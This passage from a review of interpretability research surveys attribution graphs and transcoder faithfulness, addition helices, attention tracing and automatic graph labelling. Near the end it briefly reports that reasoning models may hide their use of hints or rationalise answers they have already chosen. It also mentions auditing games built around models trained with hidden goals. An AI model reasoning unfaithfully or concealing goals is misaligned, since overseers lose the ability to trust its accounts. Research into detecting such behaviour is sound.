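In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had reported a larger advantage for CLTs than the August comparison did. In a pair of example graphs they considered representative, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the PLTs. The completeness scores, which give partial credit, were almost the same at 0.80 and 0.78. In another example, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. Both designs had 10 million features, so the CLT had many more parameters.

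Path length may account for most of the gap in replacement score. A path counts towards the score only if it avoids error nodes all the way back to the input, and longer paths have more chances to hit one. If 80% of the influence avoids error nodes at each step, about 60% ($0.8^{2.3}$) avoids them over a path of 2.3 steps. At 78% per step, only about 40% avoids them over 3.7 steps. These figures are close to the reported scores, although the calculation is rough and the path lengths come from a different prompt. A CLT could therefore score higher just by representing the computation in fewer steps, even if the model uses more.

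Ameisen and colleagues warned about this. In the PLT graph for their Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other in a chain. The CLT graph showed none of this. If the original model does the same thing, the CLT's account of it is unfaithful. When they perturbed the 18-layer model and its replacements, the two designs were broadly similar in faithfulness. PLTs were somewhat more accurate one layer after the perturbation, but errors then built up slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

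*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, published in 2026, makes a stronger case against CLTs. The researchers built a small network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

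If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The values g and h depend on c and d in the same way. The second layer has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is positive only when a differs from b and c differs from d.

The researchers then trained a CLT and a PLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced every output perfectly. The PLT's second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. The CLT had no active features in the second layer. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output, so a graph built from the CLT would show one step where the network takes two.

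The study attributes this to the sparsity penalty. A CLT's penalty for each active feature depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joined vector has length √N, whereas separate features at each layer would have a total length of N. With nine layers, for example, the lengths are 3 and 9. The usual penalty includes a tanh, so the extra decoders add even less to it when the feature is strongly active. With TopK, the extra decoders add no penalty.

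This favors CLTs that do as much as possible in early layers, and the researchers looked for signs of this in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained in the same way had active features spread fairly evenly across layers. On Gemma-2 2B, nearly all of the direct contribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers of the CLT, while in the PLT graphs it built up steadily through the model. The Gemma comparison is less controlled because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

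Other CLTs don't show the same concentration. Google DeepMind's researchers noted in the August 2025 report that the number of active features in their CLTs generally rose through the model and then dropped sharply in the last few layers. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs, the number peaked in the middle layers, but the early layers still had more active features than the difficulty of reconstructing those layers would predict, and the last layer averaged fewer than one active feature. The incentive to use early layers is probably real, but the size of its effect seems to depend on the model and the training method.

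The study's most concrete language-model example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma-2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, one group of features promoted forms of "sell" and another promoted present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorised information. The CLT graph had no equivalent of the present-tense features. Its features connected mainly to features in the first two layers that identified particular tokens or were active on almost any text, which looks like pure memorisation.

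To test whether the present-tense features were specific to the licence, the researchers had a language model generate 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of these prompts and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing the features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. These results show that the features represent something general that affects the model's output. They are weaker evidence for an intermediate step, because the steered features were in the last few layers, where they can act on the output almost directly.

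The researchers acknowledge that a lookup table is easy to learn with only 16 possible inputs and may be impractical in a real language model. They also say that the CLT could be right in the licence example, in which case the PLT shows structure that the model doesn't use. In their abstract, they describe the language-model evidence as "preliminary".

One commenter on the study wanted to see inputs outside the training set on which the CLT gave wrong answers and the PLT did better, arguing that unfaithfulness matters mainly if it leads to wrong predictions. The researchers liked the idea but replied that two methods can give the same answer on every input and still be different, such as multiplying by repeated addition and by the method taught in school. Another commenter thought the licence example might only show that this particular CLT had missed a feature. The researchers answered that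 the penalty makes such omissions systematic, and said they were working on more cases.

Their preferred remedy was to penalize each decoder vector separately, so that the penalty would grow in proportion to the number of layers a feature writes to. A commenter who was training CLTs for Qwen 3 had already tried something similar and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers, and the penalty became harder to tune. The tanh may explain this, because once it has flattened out, a longer decoder hardly increases the penalty, however researchers measure its length. Another proposal was to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With 80 layers and a limit of five, that would reduce the number of decoders from 3,240 to about 400, which might be reason enough to try it.

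### Per-layer transcoders can mislead too

Switching to PLTs would prevent a single feature from writing to several layers, but it would not guarantee a faithful account of each layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each input. It does so with two neurons per input:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

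A transcoder trained on random inputs found this solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned a feature that detected this input and produced the whole answer, and it adjusted its three ordinary features to stay inactive on that input. This is sparser, because one active feature replaces three, but the transcoder has memorised an input that the original network treats like any other.

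This complicates the licence example, because licences also appear repeatedly in training data. Either kind of transcoder might learn a feature for a repeated text even if the model handles that text in a more general way.

Olah suggested training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian, which describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. This removed the false feature in the toy example, although some of the other features remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and notes that a PLT can diverge from the model only to a limited extent, because it has to reproduce the model's real state after every layer. That limit is looser for a CLT, which can use one feature to replace several layers of computation.

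*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, whose two authors also worked on the transcoder experiments in the August 2025 report, applied a similar test to real models. It found that many transcoder features are close copies of single MLP neurons, and that these make up about half or more of the active features in late layers. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the PLT's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron-like features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. So most of the dictionary's features helped reconstruct the MLP's output but contributed little to matching how it responds to small changes.

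The same study looked briefly at two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in its own layer, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The researchers take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections don't reflect the model's own computation. But a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers might not resemble any single neuron, so this result is harder to interpret than the PLT result.

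## What the graphs leave out, and the open problems the groups listed

Some gaps in an attribution graph would remain even with a better transcoder, because they come from the choice to describe a model with separate sparse features, to freeze attention, or to look at one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues listed the limitations that had troubled them most, along with many open questions, and researchers have since made progress on several.

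### Numbers on a helix

Addition is the clearest example of what sparse features can miss. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number $a$ by its size together with its position on several circles:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

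A line combined with a circle makes a helix. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7, 17 and 57 are all at 252 degrees. To find the last digit of 57 + 39, a model can add the angles for 7 and 9, which are 252 and 324 degrees. The total, 576 degrees, is the same direction as 216 degrees, the position of 6.

To check that the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its representation of the first number with a helix fitted to a different number. At the most sensitive layer, this raised the logit of the new answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real representation of the new number. The helix worked less well on division, multiplication and a simple equation, where the models probably also use other structure.

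Attribution graphs of addition instead contain lookup-table features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as transcoders "shattering" the geometry.

The training loss allows this because it rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but not keeping similar inputs close together. Suppose a transcoder reconstructs points on a circle of radius 1. Four features pointing up, down, left and right are enough, and their activations add up to 1.27 on average. With 36 features spaced every 10 degrees, each point lies close to one of them and the total falls to about 1.00, so a penalty on total activation favours the 36 features. A penalty on the number of active features has a similar effect, because one nearby feature approximates the point well, while the four-feature version usually needs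 two. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on a circle slightly reduced their loss by tiling it with more features.

Still, the lookup tables may not be purely a product of the transcoders. Anthropic found them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different model from the three in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark also report that earlier researchers studied those same three models and concluded that individual neurons implement a collection of heuristics.

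Both kinds of description can fit the same model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Ten features, each active over a range of values, track the number of characters in the current line. The same information forms a smooth curve in a six-dimensional subspace. Some attention heads rotate this curve to line up with the curve for the line width, which lets the model detect that the line is nearly full.

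The curves give a simpler explanation than the features, whose extra pieces Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". But they needed the features to find the curves. They first tried other methods without looking at a graph and made little progress, because they were testing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

This suggests that researchers can sometimes recover the geometry from the features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) did so for days of the week and colours by grouping features and projecting the model's activations onto the span of each group's decoder vectors.

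Another approach keeps the geometry together during training. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) replaces single directions with small blocks of directions, so one block can represent a whole circle. In vision models, the resulting concepts typically had two to four dimensions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) found that this design still splits some features, and extended it to crosscoders. These methods decompose a model's activations, whereas a transcoder must reproduce the MLP's computation. The crosscoder version may be closest to practical use in graphs, since Anthropic's graphs of Claude Opus 4.6 used a type of crosscoder.

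### One prompt at a time

A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues call graphs "execution traces" for this reason, and suggest merging the graphs of many related prompts.

Merging graphs is difficult because similar prompts often activate different features. For the March 2025 paper, Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. They also tried reading the weights between features directly, since these don't depend on the prompt. This worked for some arithmetic features, but most connections were hard to understand, partly because the weights left out influence that travels through attention.

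*Circuit-Diff* (2026) takes a more modest approach and combines graphs for several phrasings of one fact. It adds up each feature's scores across token positions, rescales them within each phrasing, and discards features that change in opposite directions on different phrasings. It then averages over the $m$ phrasings:

$$M_i = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} \Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\Phi_i(p)$ is the score of feature $i$ on phrasing $p$, and $\rho$ controls whether the average favours consistency or strength. Suppose one feature scores 1 on all four phrasings and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. With $\rho = 1/2$, their averages are 1 and 0.25, so the consistent feature ranks higher. With $\rho = 2$, the averages are 1 and 2, so the order reverses.

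This can separate features tied to the fact from features tied to its wording, but it doesn't produce a general algorithm. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that averaging over more varied prompts assumes the model handles every example in the same way. Gemma-2 2B had two routes from Dallas to Austin, and if the balance between them varied from city to city, an average would hide the difference.

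### Error nodes

According to Lindsey and colleagues, many graphs contain too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits. In one example from the March 2025 paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a harmful request written in scrambled text, and the researchers wanted to know what had triggered the refusal. Features related to refusal were active just before the answer, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back any further. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this. This weakness matters for safety research because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

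Better transcoders help only gradually. Even with the best design that Zhuo and colleagues tested, more than a third of the influence on the output began at error nodes. That is an average over 100 prompts, so individual graphs can be much worse.

### Why the model attended where it did

Freezing attention leaves out the most important step in some tasks. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and gave it three options, with the correct answer, 1945, as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the options, but it didn't show why the model had attended to that letter rather than to A or C.

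Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to answer such questions. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score. The query position is the one receiving information, and the key position is the one it may draw from. Since the score is a product of the residual streams at these positions, researchers can write each stream as a sum of features and multiply out:

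$$x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^T W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are feature activations at the query and key positions, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' vectors. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

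That second step becomes harder when two transcoder features are many layers apart, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the graph then loses the exact linear edges through MLPs that transcoders provide, and its explanations may apply less well to other prompts.

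For the World War II question, the researchers found that the relevant heads attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. They tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C. They couldn't fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

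The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When the researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and separately whether it is red, the features on the word "banana" were similar, but different attention heads carried the information. One set of heads responds when two things match, and the other when they don't. Steering the heads' inputs from yellow towards red changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one it was given.

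Positions also compete for a head's attention, so researchers may need to know why the head didn't attend to other positions. Kamath and colleagues could inspect the suppressive effects by hand but had no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

In April 2026, Neuronpedia released a different form of attention tracing for Qwen3-1.7B, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. It uses replacements that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built for the attention layers as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes the attention replacements, which have many more heads than the original model but activate only a few for each token. These heads appear as nodes in the graph, and users can see which pairs of features made each one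 attend where it did. Kamath and colleagues had also tried replacing attention layers, but errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. The Qwen graphs could have the same problem.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Researchers then needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. The resulting graphs are simpler, but they explain the retrained model rather than the original.

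### Features that stay inactive

Standard graphs include only active features, but inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that become inactive when it recognises a name. To explain why the model made something up about a person, researchers would need to know what switched those features off.

To account for inactive features, Anthropic's researchers compared pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and included features that were active on either prompt. This works when researchers have a suitable comparison in mind. Lindsey and colleagues list it as an open question how to find the important features among tens of millions of inactive ones without such a comparison.

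### Automatic labelling

By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, but fully labelling one can take a researcher an hour or two. Two groups have since automated much of the labelling, using graphs of Gemma-2 2B.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features by their behaviour on related prompts. For each graph, a language model writes four or five short prompts about the same concepts. Fixed rules then sort the features by where they activate. For example, a feature that consistently peaks on "Texas" goes into a Texas supernode, and one that peaks just before "Austin" goes into a "say Austin" supernode.

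To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one entity, boosted those for another, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They compared the results with random sets containing the same number of features from the same layers:

| Task | Swaps tested | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
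| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These are best-case rates, because the researchers tried several combinations of supernodes and steering strengths for each pair and counted any success. But the random sets had the same advantage, so the labels identify something useful. The automatic labels did about as well as human ones. Steering with Texas features found through the automatic labels changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states, compared with 38 when the features came from a human-labelled graph.

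Birardi and Paulo found that in three of the four tasks, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. So a drop in the original answer is weak evidence that a label is right, and a change to the specific answer the label predicts is much better evidence. They tested only two-step factual questions and didn't measure how much the results depend on the thresholds in their rules.

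*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a simpler method, in which GPT-5 mini describes each feature from the passages that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. The method found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. The task suited the method, since GPT-5 mini was told to preserve intermediate reasoning steps.

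In their steering experiments, Patel and colleagues found that setting the intermediate features to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it. This is better evidence than the earlier Texas experiment that Gemma normally uses the intermediate step, because that experiment pushed features far outside their normal range.

Arithmetic was much harder. On about 200 addition problems, GPT-5 mini produced 1,885 supernodes, and only 12 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the names referred to digits or other tokens in the prompt. The supernodes didn't explain how the model adds, but they were coherent. On a sample of these graphs, a language model that had to pick out which of ten features belonged to a supernode was right 87% of the time, against 10% by chance.

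*ADAG* (2026) automates both grouping and description for graphs made from ordinary MLP neurons. When Patel and colleagues applied their own method to such graphs, it placed 21.6% of neurons in supernodes, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. This suggests that many neurons don't have a clear meaning on their own.

### The rest of the list

Lindsey and colleagues didn't assume that attribution graphs were the best way to find hypotheses. They listed several alternatives that may cost less:

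- reading a model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, across many prompts
- running large numbers of linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a chosen concept in a model's activations
- testing behaviour on carefully chosen prompts
- tracing an output back to the training examples responsible for it
- having AI agents propose hypotheses and test them

Some of these methods could be combined with graphs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) combines graphs with probes, as the August 2025 report had suggested. It builds graphs that explain a probe's score instead of the next token, so researchers can study how a model came to represent a concept even when the model never mentions it.

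Many of the open questions concern mechanisms that no method had explained well. One is variable binding, which is how a model tracks which properties belong to which person or object. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) has since located parts of attention that carry this information, but this is only a step towards explaining how the model uses it. Other questions include how models combine information over long texts, whether they form new circuits while reading a prompt, whether they store a fact in one place or several, and how they choose between competing mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues also asked whether graphs could scale to prompts of thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

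The groups also asked whether researchers could avoid transcoders by training models to be sparse from the start. OpenAI has trained such a model on Python code, in which most connections are zero. Lin and colleagues released a viewer for its MLPs in April 2026 and warned that the work was not fully validated. A separate project is testing whether people can write a short program that predicts when a given connection matters. This is a demanding test of understanding, but success would apply only to a small model built for the purpose rather than to the models people use.

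A reasoning model's chain of thought can't always be trusted. The model may work backwards from an answer it has already chosen, use a hint without mentioning it, or make a mistake. Lindsey and colleagues wanted ways to tell these cases apart. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes tracing circuits for selected words in the reasoning and combining them into a graph for each sentence.

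Finally, the groups wanted objective tests of whether any of these tools improve understanding. They proposed a benchmark of auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a secret and others try to discover it. Existing examples ranged from a model hiding a single word to one with a complex hidden goal. They also suggested measuring how long researchers using different tools take to correctly explain a surprising behaviour. The arithmetic labels scored well on a standard measure but missed the mechanism, which shows why such tests matter.

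Some of the teams have continued to work in this area. Besides the Opus 4.6 graphs and the Neuronpedia updates, in May 2026 Anthropic released a tool for studying attention heads (*HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear from these releases how much of the teams' effort now goes into attribution graphs rather than the alternatives.
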